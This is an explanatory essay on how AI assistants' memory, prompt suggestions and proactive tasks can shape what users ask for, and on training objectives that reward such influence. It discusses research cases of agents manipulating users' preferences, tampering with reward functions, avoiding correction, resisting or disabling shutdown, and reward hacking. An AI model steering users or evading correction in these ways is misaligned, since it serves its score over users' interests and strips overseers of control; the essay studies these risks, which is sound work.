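# How AI assistants can shape what their users ask for next: memory, suggestions and long-term relationships

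## How can an assistant influence the instructions it will receive?

An AI assistant is a program that answers questions and carries out tasks in response to messages in ordinary language. ChatGPT, from OpenAI, and Claude, from Anthropic, are two widely used examples. Each runs on a large language model, a neural network that produces text piece by piece based on the text it has been given. In the simplest arrangement, the user writes a request, the model writes a reply, and the user alone works out what to ask next. Some assistants now also keep notes about a user from one conversation to the next, some draft the user's next message, and some offer or begin work that nobody requested. Each of these features lets the assistant influence the instructions it later receives.

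An assistant's principal is the person or organisation whose instructions it should follow. The term comes from law and economics, where a principal delegates work to an agent. The principal is usually the user, but a company that builds a product on another firm's model can also be a principal. An instruction is anything the principal asks for, whether a question, a task or a standing rule such as "always answer in French".

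Developers train models partly by reinforcement learning. The model produces an answer or a series of actions, a person or program scores the result, and the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. The score, called the reward, may come from a user's rating, from a second model that predicts such ratings, or from an automatic check, such as whether software passes its tests. For most products, training and use are separate stages, so the model does not change immediately when a user accepts a suggestion. The acceptance can shape a later model only if the developer collects it and turns it into a reward.

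Steering means changing what a principal later asks for in a way that raises the assistant's reward, whether or not the change serves the principal. (AI companies more often use the word to mean the user directing the assistant.) Influence is a broader term, and much of it is harmless. For example, a travel answer that mentions a night train will lead some readers to ask about night trains, and they may be glad to have learned of them.

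### Memory

A language model by itself carries nothing over from one conversation to the next. An assistant can use something from last month only if software stores it and adds it to the model's input along with the new message. This stored information is called persistent memory. The model then responds to the combined text, and the user may have typed only a small part of it.

OpenAI has built three versions of memory for ChatGPT, and each has shifted more of the decision about what to record from the user to the system. The first, saved memories, arrived in April 2024. According to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, the June 2026 announcement of the newest version, ChatGPT wrote these notes only during a conversation and relied on strong cues, such as a request to remember a trip to Singapore in July. The notes became outdated, and one about a July trip could remain on the list long after July. Users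 also had a separate field for custom instructions. OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* explains that custom instructions hold guidance the user writes directly, while memory picks up details from conversations.

In April 2025 OpenAI added a background process, which it calls dreaming, that goes through a user's past chats and writes notes from them without anyone asking. Willison (2025), a software developer, quotes the 10 April announcement that memory could draw on all of a user's earlier conversations. OpenAI kept the list of saved memories because this first version of dreaming did not work well enough alone.

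The memory system that OpenAI began to release on 4 June 2026 uses a process called dreaming. The Decoder's *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you* reports that the 2024 version kept a list of facts, while the new one writes a prose profile under headings such as work, hobbies and travel. The process also updates its notes, so that a planned trip becomes a past one. Depending on the user's plan and region, it can draw on past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, stored files and connected apps such as Gmail, according to OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT*. ChatGPT looks for personal context when that seems likely to improve the answer, rather than searching all of this material for every reply. It can use what it finds to word a web search, so a remembered diet or home town can affect which restaurants the user is shown. According to the 4 June entry in OpenAI's *ChatGPT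 release notes*, ChatGPT itself determines which details matter most.

OpenAI tested the three versions against its own three criteria for good memory: carrying useful context forward, following the user's preferences and constraints, and staying current as time passes. On recall of facts about the user, The Decoder reports success rates of 41.5% for the 2024 saved memories, 67.9% for the 2025 system and 82.8% for the 2026 system. On preferences, the scores were 31.4%, 55.3% and 71.3%; the 2025 figure comes from Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization*. On staying current, the score rose from 52.2% in 2025 to 75.1% in 2026.

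These large gains are in how the model replies to requests that the tester fixed in advance. In the recall test, the model receives a prompt that calls for some fact about the user, and it scores if it uses the fact correctly. The other two parts follow the same pattern, testing, for example, whether a vegetarian who asks for meal plans gets vegetarian ones. None of OpenAI's three criteria measures whether memory changes what users request, so a memory system that led people, over a year, to ask for quite different things would score exactly as well as one that left their requests alone.

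Users can inspect and correct much of what the system holds. A summary page shows the highlights of the profile, and the user can type a correction, highlight a passage to amend it, or mark a topic with "Don't mention this again". Under some replies, a list of sources shows which past chat, file or email contributed. OpenAI says the summary may omit details that are less relevant, unsuitable for a summary, or drawn from sources it does not display individually. The list under a reply may also not show every factor that shaped it. Choosing "Don't mention this again" makes future references less frequent but does not remove the original source, and deleting a chat does not necessarily delete a saved memory that came from it.

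Some of the memories an assistant stores are instructions. OpenAI counts direct orders about replies, such as never to mention a certain person again, among a user's preferences. In *Memory Summary should not replace Saved Memories*, a thread on OpenAI's community forum, one customer objects to the newer system because they had used the old list as a "lightweight configuration layer", a set of explicit rules for the assistant to follow. When a background process rewrites such a list as a summary, the assistant is editing its own instructions. The summary may be faithful, but the user has to read it to find out.

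Memory can also affect what the user asks for later. In one of OpenAI's demonstrations, an underwater photographer asks what to buy so that the flash will set its own brightness. Without memory, ChatGPT gives a general shopping list. With memory, it gives a better answer by taking into account the two kinds of flash the photographer owns. It recommends a trigger that works automatically with one and advises setting the other by hand. If the photographer follows this advice, ChatGPT will remember the new trigger as part of their equipment, and their next question about accessories will start from a choice that the assistant helped to make.

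### Prompt suggestions

Memory affects the background to a request, but a model can also write the request itself as a prompt suggestion, which the user can send with a click or a key press. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, shows these suggestions in grey in the input box. The product's documentation page *Keyboard shortcuts* explains how they work.

When a session opens, Claude Code's prompt box shows an example command based on files the user has worked on recently. After each reply, Claude Code can send a short background request to the session's model for a likely next prompt, based on the conversation so far. The suggestion might be the second step of a request that had several parts, or a natural continuation of the work. Pressing Tab or the right arrow key puts the suggestion into the box, where the user can edit it, and Enter sends it. Typing anything else dismisses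 it. Claude Code skips suggestions in some situations, such as after a reply that ended in an error or in planning mode. The background request counts towards the user's usage limits, but adds little to them because it reuses text the model has already processed.

The same model proposes the work and carries it out, and once the user presses Enter, its proposal appears in the conversation as the user's own message. A suggestion can affect what the user asks for in two ways. It may give the user a new idea. It also makes one of the ideas the user already had easier to request than the rest, since accepting the suggestion takes two key presses and asking for anything else takes a typed sentence. A programmer who was undecided between writing tests and adding a feature may do whichever appears as the grey suggestion.

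If a user leaves many suggestions in a row unused, Claude Code shows them less often and displays a notice that using one will bring them back. This rule adjusts how often suggestions appear without changing their content. It involves no training, so it differs from rewarding a model for suggestions that users accept.

OpenAI introduced a close equivalent, "composer predictions", for its programming agent Codex on 9 October 2026. They are on by default for Pro subscribers who have the test version. Pressing Tab accepts a prediction but, as in Claude Code, does not send it.

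An assistant can also influence the next instruction by telling the user about something they may have missed, rather than by suggesting the next step. Claude Code has a feature called "You should know", which is off by default. When it is on, a second copy of the model occasionally rereads the conversation and looks for one such point, for example a trade-off that Claude made without mentioning it. The user can dismiss the resulting note, or quote it in the prompt box and add a question.

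### Proactive proposals

Both features so far depend on the user to begin. A proactive task proposal is a task that the assistant offers, prepares or starts without being asked. Fidji Simo, OpenAI's head of applications, explains the reasoning behind such products in *A new paradigm of proactive, steerable AI*. Simo writes that chat still requires people to give specific instructions and to understand what the system can do, and that agents that act on a user's behalf are meant to be the next step.

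ChatGPT Pulse, an early version of the idea that OpenAI launched in September 2025, used the memory of past chats to suggest things the user might take up. Axios' *With new app, ChatGPT prompts you* (2025) quotes Simo's aim of helping people make progress "even when you don't think — or know how — to ask". Newcomers often do not know what to type, so this addresses a real difficulty. But when an assistant acts before the user has decided what they want, the user has little to compare its proposal with.

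Pulse no longer exists as a separate product. OpenAI announced its end on 17 June 2026 and moved proactive updates into scheduled tasks. These tasks run at set times or monitor websites and connected apps and notify the user when there is something to report. Former Pulse users could ask for a daily briefing based on their interests and past chats. According to OpenAI's release notes, Plus and Pro subscribers have also been able since 25 August to set tasks that start when a Gmail message arrives, someone posts in a channel on the workplace chat service Slack, or proposed code changes on GitHub.

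The user describes what such a task should watch for and what to do about it. Later, the outside app sends an automatic signal, known as a webhook, and ChatGPT carries out the stored instruction on whatever has just come in. If a step needs approval, the task pauses until the user has looked at it. OpenAI's examples include drafting next steps after a client shares feedback in Slack, and The Next Web's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Work, an agent built to finish the job* adds some from an earlier launch, such as refreshing a meeting agenda or updating a presentation when comments arrive by email. The user asks for these tasks once, in general terms, and the assistant proposes the specific "next steps" each time.

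On 29 September 2026, OpenAI introduced dots, always-on agents that pursue a goal between conversations. Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent*, reports that a dot can monitor ongoing work, suggest or complete next steps, and carry context between ChatGPT and workplace chat services. Since late October, dots have also texted some subscribers unprompted with updates that may be relevant.

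Approval remains the main check on all this. According to *Mga note ng pag-release*, the Filipino edition of OpenAI's release notes, a dot has been able to prepare purchases since November, and the user reviews the merchant, items, total and card before authorising payment with a face or fingerprint scan. Approval lets users stop things they recognise as unwanted. It is a weaker check on what the dot chooses to propose, because a person who approves a prepared purchase has seen one option and may never learn what else the dot could have found.

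### One week with all three

The features are easiest to understand together, since the output of each can become the input of another. Suppose a freelance web developer with a ChatGPT Pro subscription maintains a bicycle shop's website. On Monday she asks how much to charge for a year's maintenance, and mentions that the owner finds the site slow. The background process adds to her profile that she is working on the speed of a client's site, although she only mentioned the owner's complaint.

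Since August, ChatGPT's home page has shown some subscribers suggestions based on their conversation history. On Tuesday it offers to plan a speed overhaul for the shop. She clicks and receives a five-step plan. On Wednesday she hands the first step to Codex. When it finishes, a suggested message appears about compressing the product photographs. She presses Tab and then Enter, and does the same for two more steps. On Thursday the owner emails about an invoice. A task she set up in September drafts next steps whenever a client writes. The task has access to her profile, and its draft includes a second phase of speed work. She approves it. By the following Monday her profile describes her as a specialist in website performance, and the home page bases its suggestions on that.

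She could have declined any of these steps, and none of them was foolish. But the question about price was the only request she composed herself that week. The rest came from the assistant's wording or followed from its plan. The log of her chats wouldn't show whether she had won a grateful client and more paid work or spent three days on something the owner would never have paid for.

### Influence, incentive and learning

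Interpreting such a week as evidence that the assistant is trying to create work for itself conflates three claims that need different evidence.

The weakest claim is that the features influenced the developer, meaning that her requests differed from those she would have made without them. Even this does not follow from the log, because she might have planned the speed overhaul anyway. To establish it, somebody would have to compare people who have a feature with similar people who do not. Even then, the claim would not explain how the model came to behave as it did, since a printed list of "things to try" on her desk could also influence her requests, although a list receives no reward.

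A stronger claim is that training rewards the influence. This claim is about the training objective, so it can be true even if no user ever changes a request. An objective contains an influence incentive if behaviour that changes the user's later requests or ratings would score higher under it. For example, if the score rises whenever a user accepts a suggestion, the suggestion she is most likely to accept will score higher on average than the one that would help her most, when the two differ. The incentive is absent if the score depends only on whether Codex compressed the photographs correctly, because persuading her to request the compression would not raise the score.

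Public documents don't fully settle this. OpenAI may use chats and remembered information from personal accounts to improve its models, unless the user switches that setting off. The developer's week could therefore influence a later model, but it is unclear which parts of the week, if any, would count as success. Continued use does affect plugin recommendations in ChatGPT. Since August 2026, these have favoured plugins, which connect ChatGPT to other services, that people keep using after they install them. But that rule only ranks plugins, so it isn't evidence of how OpenAI rewards the language model.

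Meta plans to fund Muse, its free consumer agent, by taking a cut of transactions, according to *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026). That would give Meta a commercial interest in more purchases, but the model would gain an incentive to influence users only if its training score included purchases or something correlated with them.

The strongest claim is that a model has learned to influence its users because training rewarded it for doing so. An incentive does not guarantee this, because the behaviour may never occur during training, or other parts of the reward may outweigh it. To show that it happened, researchers need to compare models, for example the same model before and after training, or two copies trained on different rewards, and find a difference in how they treat the user's future requests.

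The model's behaviour alone cannot decide between these claims, because the same habit could come from different kinds of training. In another of OpenAI's memory demonstrations, ChatGPT plans a few free days in Singapore, then ends by asking for the exact dates and offering to turn the outline into a day-by-day schedule. Many users would accept, so the reply has influenced the next request. The model could have learned this habit from its training texts, where human advisers often end the same way. Raters might have preferred replies that ended with an offer because the offers were useful, or a reward for longer conversations might have favoured them because they kept people typing.

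## When would an assistant score better by changing what its user wants?

To find out whether a training objective contains an influence incentive, one can write down how the total score depends on the user's later requests, then compare the totals with and without a change in those requests. Researchers usually model this as a Markov decision process, in which an agent repeatedly observes the state of its surroundings and takes an action that affects the next state. A reward function scores what happens at each step. In the standard version, the reward function is not part of the state, so the agent cannot alter it. This works well for a chess program but poorly for an assistant, because an assistant's reply can affect what the user asks for later, and therefore the standard by which its later replies are judged.

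The remedy is to make the instruction part of the state. *Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) does this for an agent's goal by splitting every state into the goal and everything else, so the same surroundings with a different goal count as a different state. For an assistant, the goal is the user's current instruction. Each reply can then affect both the user's affairs (a file, a booking, something learned) and the next instruction.

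Suppose the user gives instruction g₁ now, g₂ at the next step and g₃ after that. Write R₂(g) for how well the second step goes when judged by instruction g, and likewise for the other steps. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later steps count for less. A developer could then add up the score in at least three ways:

- Goal-steering evaluation: R₁(g₁) + γR₂(g₂) + γ²R₃(g₃) + … Each step counts by the instruction in force at that step.
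- Goal-preserving evaluation: R₁(g₁) + γR₂(g₁) + γ²R₃(g₁) + … Every step counts by the present instruction.
- Myopic training: R₁(g₁). Only the present step counts.

These names describe what each rule can reward, which may not be what the developer intended. A developer who has users rate every answer and trains on the sum of the ratings in a conversation is using goal-steering evaluation, perhaps without realizing it. If a grader instead judges the whole conversation against the user's opening request, the evaluation is goal-preserving.

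### A worked example

A shop owner uses a programming assistant to look after an online shop that sometimes loses orders. She wants to find the cause, a hard kind of task at which the assistant succeeds 40% of the time. She might settle instead for a message that warns customers when an order fails, which is easy and which the assistant gets right 90% of the time. Today she has asked for something small. If the assistant does only that, there is a 30% chance that she will ask for the warning message next. If it also nudges her by remarking that faults of this kind are rarely worth chasing, the chance rises to 70%.

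Goal-steering evaluation scores the next step by whether the assistant does whatever she then asks for. Without the nudge, the expected success rate is 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.55. With it, the rate is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.75. The nudge may lower today's score, for instance because she finds it irritating and rates the answer lower. It still raises the total score if today's loss is below 0.20γ, which is 0.18 when γ is 0.9. If the nudge shifted all her later requests in the same way, the gain would be 0.20 × (0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 1.8, more than a perfect score on today's job.

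The 0.20 gain comes from multiplying how much the nudge raises the chance of an easy request (0.4) by how much better the assistant does at easy requests than at hard ones (0.5). If either is zero, the assistant has no incentive to nudge her. An assistant that was better at hard requests would gain by pushing her towards those instead. Her interests don't enter the calculation, so the gain in score is 0.20 whether the remark is sound advice or loses her a year of orders.

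Goal-preserving evaluation counts only her present wish, to find the cause. If she asks for the warning message next, the assistant writes it, but the fault remains and the assistant scores zero for that step. The expected score is 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28 without the nudge and 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12 with it. If the assistant could make sure she stuck to the hard task, the expected score would be 0.40.

| Expected score at the next step | No nudge | Nudge towards the easy task | Holding her to the hard task |
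|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-steering evaluation | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.40 |
| Goal-preserving evaluation | 0.28 | 0.12 | 0.40 |
| Myopic training | not counted | not counted | not counted |

So goal-preserving evaluation stops rewarding the assistant for the nudge but starts rewarding it for keeping the user from changing her mind. The assistant could score better by arguing that warnings only hide faults, or by never mentioning that a warning is possible. It would get the same reward even if she had an excellent reason to change course, such as a plan to replace the whole ordering system next month.

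Myopic training favors none of the three columns over the others, so it discourages interfering if that lowers today's score at all. But the remark could also raise today's score. If she enjoys hearing that her problem is not worth worrying about and rates the answer higher for it, myopic training rewards the remark, and her next request changes as a side effect.

### Users whose standards change

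The shop owner changes her request but not how she judges results. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) covers the wider case, where an AI system can affect anything that influences a person's evaluations, including beliefs and moods. Its model gives a person a separate reward function for each combination of these influences. One objective it studies, "real-time reward", scores each moment by the person's view at that moment, as goal-steering evaluation does. Another, "initial reward", scores every moment by the person's view at the start, as goal-preserving evaluation does.

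In the main example from Carroll and colleagues, a system can show a man called Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob initially gives doing nothing 10 points and the conspiracy theories −100. Seeing them once turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who gives them +100. Over two steps, showing him the theories each time totals 0 and leaving him alone totals 20. Over three steps, the totals are 100 and 30, and the gap widens with every further step. Carroll and colleagues also prove that when a person can change once and cannot change back, real-time reward favours causing the change if the changed person yields a higher average score in the long run and the system plans far enough ahead.

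A defender of real-time reward might answer that by these numbers Bob is better off as a conspiracy theorist, and that if he really dreaded the change he should have scored it lower than −100. Carroll and colleagues reply that adding the points assumes Bob uses the same scale before and after the change. If the present Bob may lower his score to block the change, the later Bob may raise his to secure it, and neither has a reason to stop. I think another of their examples is harder to answer. A person gives 5 points to being left alone and 0 to being influenced. After the influence, the same person gives 25 to being left alone and 20 to being influenced. Both versions of the person prefer that the system do nothing, yet a system maximising real-time reward would influence them at every step but the last, because the influenced person scores everything 20 points higher. For an assistant trained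 on ratings, the equivalent would be a user who has started to rate everything more generously.

Scoring by initial wishes would have protected Bob as he was at first. But if the scoring begins when Bob is already a conspiracy theorist, the same objective favours showing him conspiracy material indefinitely, and drawing him back if he loses interest. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. A developer who periodically collects fresh preferences may not undo it, because by then Bob asks for more of the same material.

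Serving a person's initial wishes can also push the person away from them. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although it would not make him happy. He is doing nothing about it, but his assistant could motivate him. Once he lives as a poet, he dislikes it and rates each further step at −10. If the assistant is scored only by his original ambition, its best policy is to make him a poet and keep encouraging him forever, even though he no longer wants to be one. In the shop owner's case, the same rule preserved her wish because the fault she wanted found would be found only if she kept asking. Goal-preserving evaluation therefore protects an instruction only to the extent that the instruction helps bring about the result it describes.

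Shortening the system's horizon, the number of steps over which it adds up reward, doesn't fully solve the problem either. A short horizon rules out influence that takes many steps to carry out or to make up for the reward it gives up at first. But it also makes the system ignore long-term harm. In another of the paper's examples, clickbait earns more reward now but leaves users disillusioned later, so a system that counts only one step chooses clickbait, while one that counts enough steps avoids it. It can also be hard to tell whether a system has a short horizon, especially when its developer keeps retraining it on long-term measures.

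Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives. One scores the whole interaction by the person's view at the end, which resembles asking for a rating afterwards. It constrains the system least because it ignores the views the person held earlier. The most cautious objective accepts only behaviour that every version of the person rates at least as highly as the system doing nothing. In Bob's case, that rules out everything except doing nothing. None of the eight avoids both unwanted influence and excessive caution.

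A better formula alone will probably not settle the matter. Carroll and colleagues retell Bob's story with Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her sofa, and a digital trainer that can nudge her to exercise. She does not want the nudge beforehand but is glad of it afterwards. The numbers are the same as Bob's, yet most readers will want the system to leave Bob alone, and many will want it to nudge Diana. The difference between the cases must therefore lie outside the mathematics. Putting the instruction into the state includes the change of mind in the calculation, but somebody still has to decide whose view counts.

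### Control incentives in causal diagrams

The calculations so far needed success rates and probabilities that a developer will rarely have. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) offers a test that needs only a causal influence diagram, which shows what affects what. A square stands for the agent's decision, a diamond for the quantity the agent is meant to maximise, and circles for everything else. Arrows show causal influence.

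Everitt and colleagues' central concept is the instrumental control incentive. Suppose an agent could change how its decision affects a variable X, such as the user's opinions, without changing the decision's other effects. There is an instrumental control incentive on X if such a change would alter the expected score, whichever optimal policy the agent follows. They prove that a diagram allows this incentive exactly when a chain of arrows leads from the decision to X and from X to the score.

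They apply this to a system that recommends posts and earns reward for clicks. The posts affect the user's opinions, which affect the clicks, so the system may have an incentive to change those opinions, for example by stirring up emotions that make clicks easier to predict. The opinions the user held beforehand also affect the clicks, but the system's decision can't affect them, so it has no incentive to control them. The incentive to change opinions disappears if the reward is instead the number of clicks that a separately trained model predicts for the user as they originally were.

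For the shop owner's assistant, we look for a causal chain from today's reply, through her next request, to the score. Under goal-steering evaluation, her request affects the score in two ways, by determining both which task the assistant attempts and the standard for judging it. Under goal-preserving evaluation, her next request no longer sets the standard, but the assistant still does what she asks, and that decides whether anyone finds the fault. Under myopic training, the diagram leaves out the next step's score, so the chain has no end point.

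The diagram identifies the two objectives that can reward influence without using numbers, but it can't show the direction of the influence or the strength of the incentive. An arrow shows only that one thing can depend on another. For that reason, *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) uses its diagrams only to rule incentives out, not to prove that one exists. Even ruling one out requires a correct diagram. A developer who forgot that today's reply goes into the assistant's memory, and from there into next week's suggestions, could wrongly conclude that the system has no incentive to influence its user.

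Control incentives also leave out side effects. For example, the soothing remark that raised today's rating also changes the user's next request, even though the myopic score doesn't count that request. Carroll and colleagues therefore use a broader definition: an objective has an incentive for influence whenever every optimal policy makes the person's evaluations develop differently than they would have if the system had done nothing. This definition requires someone to specify what doing nothing means. *Constructive Alignment* (2026), which proposes limits on how far and how fast a system may shift preferences, also measures the shift against a baseline, and notes that the right baseline varies with culture and with a person's stage of development. For an assistant, the baseline could be the user's life without it or the same assistant with its suggestions switched off, and the two would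 give different answers.

### Agents that foresee a change and agents that ignore it

Goal-preserving evaluation leaves open whether the assistant's predictions take into account that it will follow any new instruction from the user. The question first came up for agents that can rewrite their own goals. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that a sufficiently intelligent agent will protect its goal, because a future self with the same goal is more likely to achieve it.

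*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) formalizes this argument and shows where it fails. In one example, an agent plays chess through a text interface with a bug that lets a certain command replace the agent's goal with one that is always fully satisfied. If the agent judges the future by whatever goal it will then have, its best choice is to use the command. If it judges by its present goal and foresees the command's effect, it has no reason to use it, because its future self would no longer try to win. The paper concludes that self-modification is harmless only when the agent both judges the future by its present goal and foresees the effects of modifying itself.

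For an assistant, that conclusion has an awkward side, which comes out in the 2019 paper on reward tampering. There an agent moves around a small grid, pushing rocks and diamonds into a goal area. Its user wants diamonds, but by mistake the reward function pays for rocks. If the agent steps on the square where the user stands, the user corrects the reward function. The agent can also step on other squares that change the reward function directly. Everitt and colleagues work out what the best policy would be for agents of different designs:

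- An ordinary agent, which adds up whatever reward it receives, alters the reward function so that both rocks and diamonds pay, and collects both.
- An agent that judges by its present reward function and foresees changes to it leaves those squares alone, but also avoids the user, and gathers rocks.
- An agent that judges by its present reward function and plans as if that function will never change has no reason to avoid the user or to alter anything, and gathers diamonds as intended.

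The same foresight that kept the chess player honest leads the grid agent to avoid being corrected. According to the paper, the better design depends on whether it matters more to protect the reward function from accidents or to let the user change it. Letting the user change it will usually matter more for an assistant whose user is entitled to change her mind.

In the shop owner's case, the goal-preserving scores of 0.28, 0.12 and 0.40 belong to an assistant that foresees changes in what she wants. An assistant that ignores those changes would score each option as if it were going to look for the fault next, whatever she said. Every option then scores 0.40, so the assistant has no reason to nudge her or hold her back. If she does ask for the warning message, the assistant plans again from the new instruction and writes it. Carroll and colleagues point out that this is essentially their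 initial-reward objective, replanned at every step. It only partly solves the problem in Derek's case, because the assistant still urges him towards poetry while he has the ambition, though it stops once he is averse to it.

One assumption behind the result for agents that ignore changes is that the reward function is private, meaning that it affects the world only through what the agent does. A user's wishes are not private in this sense, because users act on them. While the shop owner wants to find the fault, she may dig out old log files that the assistant needs, but she won't if she loses interest. An assistant could then have a reason to keep her interested even if it ignored how her next request would affect its own behaviour.

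Hudson's definition of corrigibility offers another way to check an objective. A goal is corrigible if guaranteeing that it would survive every update sent through the proper channels would never change which actions are best. Goal-preserving evaluation with foresight fails this check. Without that guarantee, holding the shop owner to the hard task is the single best option. If her instruction were guaranteed to stay the same, all three options would tie at 0.40, and the assistant would gain nothing by holding her to the hard task.

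Hudson also shows how an attempted fix can create the opposite problem. In a small grid, an agent heads for a target and must cross a square that may trigger a request to shut down. By default, the best policy is to refuse the request. If the designer forbids refusals, the best policy is to detour to press a button that stops requests from arriving. If the designer instead rewards the agent for accepting requests, the best policy is to trigger requests that nobody would otherwise have made. A developer who rewarded an assistant for every change of mind it accommodated would make the same mistake.

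### From an incentive to a learned habit

Everything above concerns objectives and the policies that would maximise them, but training may produce a network that falls far short of the maximum. Everitt and colleagues (2019) consider only the objective that drives training, and leave aside whether the learned model pursues it. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) makes a related distinction between a control incentive, which exists when optimal policies would gain from controlling something, and an intention, which concerns an agent's reasons for choosing its policy.

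The learning procedure matters as well as the objective, because the same environment and rewards can produce an agent that foresees interference or one that ignores it. Q-learning and Sarsa, two such procedures, both keep a running estimate of each action's value. After every step, Q-learning updates the estimate as if the agent will take the best available action next, while Sarsa uses an action that the agent does take. This difference affects behavior when somebody sometimes overrides the agent. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (2021) found that Q-learning ignores the overrides, whereas Sarsa can learn a policy that takes account of them. *Causal Machine Learning*, a 2022 survey, adds that one version of Sarsa tries to disable the off-switch. Another natural version, however, ends up behaving like Q-learning.

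Training data also limit what an agent can learn about goal changes. Research on goal-following agents commonly gives the agent one goal at the start of each episode (a separate run of training) and keeps it fixed until the end, as in *Hindsight policy gradients* (2017) and *Adversarial Intrinsic Motivation for Reinforcement Learning* (2021). In such data g₁, g₂ and g₃ are all the same, so goal-steering and goal-preserving evaluation give every episode an identical score, and training can't favour one over the other. What the agent does when a user changes course then depends on how its habits carry over to a situation it has never met. They may carry over well. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021) describes an agent that adapted easily when its goal changed halfway through an episode, although nobody had trained it for that. This shows that the agent could follow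 a new goal, but not whether it would have tried to cause or prevent the change.

The two rules can differ only if instructions respond to what the agent does. *What Information Buys in Active Inference* (2026) calls goals "oblivious" if they are fixed before the first episode and "adaptive" if they are chosen based on the agent's history. Real users are adaptive, but a simulated user who reads out a prepared list of requests is oblivious. Training with such a user would never reward a model for steering, because the next request on the list arrives whatever the model does.

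To learn goal-steering evaluation, a model would need training episodes that contain a reply, a later request that the reply affected, and a score for the work on that request. The training procedure would have to credit some of that score to the earlier reply, and the model would have to produce nudges occasionally during training. If each episode ends with the conversation, the model could learn this way to steer within a conversation but not from one week to the next.

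The effect must also be large enough to distinguish from chance. If we roughly require a difference of two standard errors, distinguishing a success rate of 0.55 from one of 0.75 takes about 45 conversations with the remark and 45 without. If the remark had raised the chance of an easy request only from 0.30 to 0.32, the success rate would have risen by 0.01, and detecting that would take about 20,000 conversations of each kind. A company with millions of users has that many conversations, but in a small training run such a weak effect would probably be indistinguishable from chance.

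Goal-preserving evaluation requires different data, in which real or simulated users change their minds in ways the assistant could affect and the grader keeps marking by the old instruction. This could happen by accident, for instance if a grading model saw only the first message and the final result. A model trained this way would lose points whenever a user dropped the original task, and could learn to discourage users from doing so. Small trained agents do sometimes learn the behavior that such an incentive rewards. Hudson reports that standard training methods produced agents that resist updates even in very simple grids.

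In the shop owner's case, a model that had learned to steer would encourage the owner to choose the warning message, while one that had learned to preserve instructions would discourage it. A model might also recommend the warning because human programmers often do. To distinguish this from steering, the developer could repeat the training with tasks on which the assistant succeeded equally often at finding faults and writing warnings. The product of differences would then be zero, so training would no longer reward steering, but advice copied from people should stay much the same.

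## Does training on accepted suggestions and completed proposals reward steering?

Cursor is a code editor with built-in AI, and its Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit. Whenever the programmer types a character or moves the cursor, the model either suggests an edit, which the programmer can accept by pressing Tab, or shows nothing. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, explains how the company behind Cursor trains the model on these choices. It is the clearest public account of an acceptance reward, a training signal that is high when the user accepts the assistant's suggestion.

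Cursor trains its model with a policy gradient method, which treats the model as a policy, a rule that gives every possible action a probability in each situation. Because the model acts partly at random, it tries different edits in similar situations, and sometimes shows nothing. Cursor rewards each action according to what the programmer did, and adjusts the model to favour the better-rewarded ones. The method requires suggestions from the version now in training, so after each adjustment Cursor releases the new version to its users and collects fresh responses. Each round takes 1.5 to 2 hours, during which the model handles some 25 to 33 million of its more than 400 million daily requests. Most other AI companies release a new model every few months and train it on fixed collections of data or on the judgments of paid raters.

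To illustrate the reward, Jackson and colleagues suppose that the model should show an edit only if the programmer has at least a 25% chance of accepting it. An accepted edit then earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing the edit is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25.

This is positive exactly when p is above 25%. The model only has to learn which edits tend to earn more than zero, so it doesn't need to be given p. Cursor's actual reward also accounts for an edit's size and the possibility of jumping to another place in the code and showing more suggestions there.

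The resulting model makes 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and programmers accept them at a 28% higher rate. Programmers therefore accept about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) and see far fewer that they don't want. So rewarding acceptance doesn't have to make an assistant pushier. The penalty for rejections matters because without it, showing a suggestion would never score worse than showing nothing.

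### Acceptable suggestions and useful ones

The formula p − 0.25 has no term for how much a suggestion helps. Suppose the model can show either a valuable edit that the programmer has a 40% chance of accepting, perhaps because it takes effort to check, or a trivial one with an 80% chance. The expected reward is 0.15 for the valuable edit and 0.55 for the trivial one. If the valuable edit would save ten minutes and the trivial one five seconds, the expected savings are four minutes and four seconds. The reward can reasonably guide whether the model interrupts at all, but it is poorly suited to choosing between two suggestions.

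According to GitHub's *The road to better completions*, the company optimised the original version of Copilot, its code-suggestion tool, for the highest possible acceptance rate, then realised that this could favour many short, simple suggestions. *When to Show a Suggestion?* (2023) found a similar bias by experiment. Its researchers trained a model on records of programmers' choices to predict acceptance, then used it to score suggestions of different lengths. The highest-scoring suggestion often ended within the first few lines of the solution.

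GitHub now also measures how many accepted characters stay in the programmer's code, which excludes text that people accept and soon delete. During reinforcement learning, an early version of its newer model produced long completions with too many comments. GitHub calls this reward hacking, which means scoring well on a training signal in a way its designers did not want. GitHub then began to penalise unnecessary comments.

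A preference for short edits distorts what the programmer is offered. Unlike an edit to a file, a prompt suggestion that the user accepts becomes the next request to the assistant.

*From Clicks to Preference* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system at the Chinese company ByteDance in which a model suggests three possible next questions after each reply. The stated objective is to maximise the probability that the user clicks one of them. The team first prompted an existing model for suggestions to collect clicks, then trained a model on the suggestions users had clicked. It also trained a reward model to tell clicked suggestions from unclicked ones, and used this reward model in reinforcement learning. In live tests, the click rate rose by 34% relative to the baseline.

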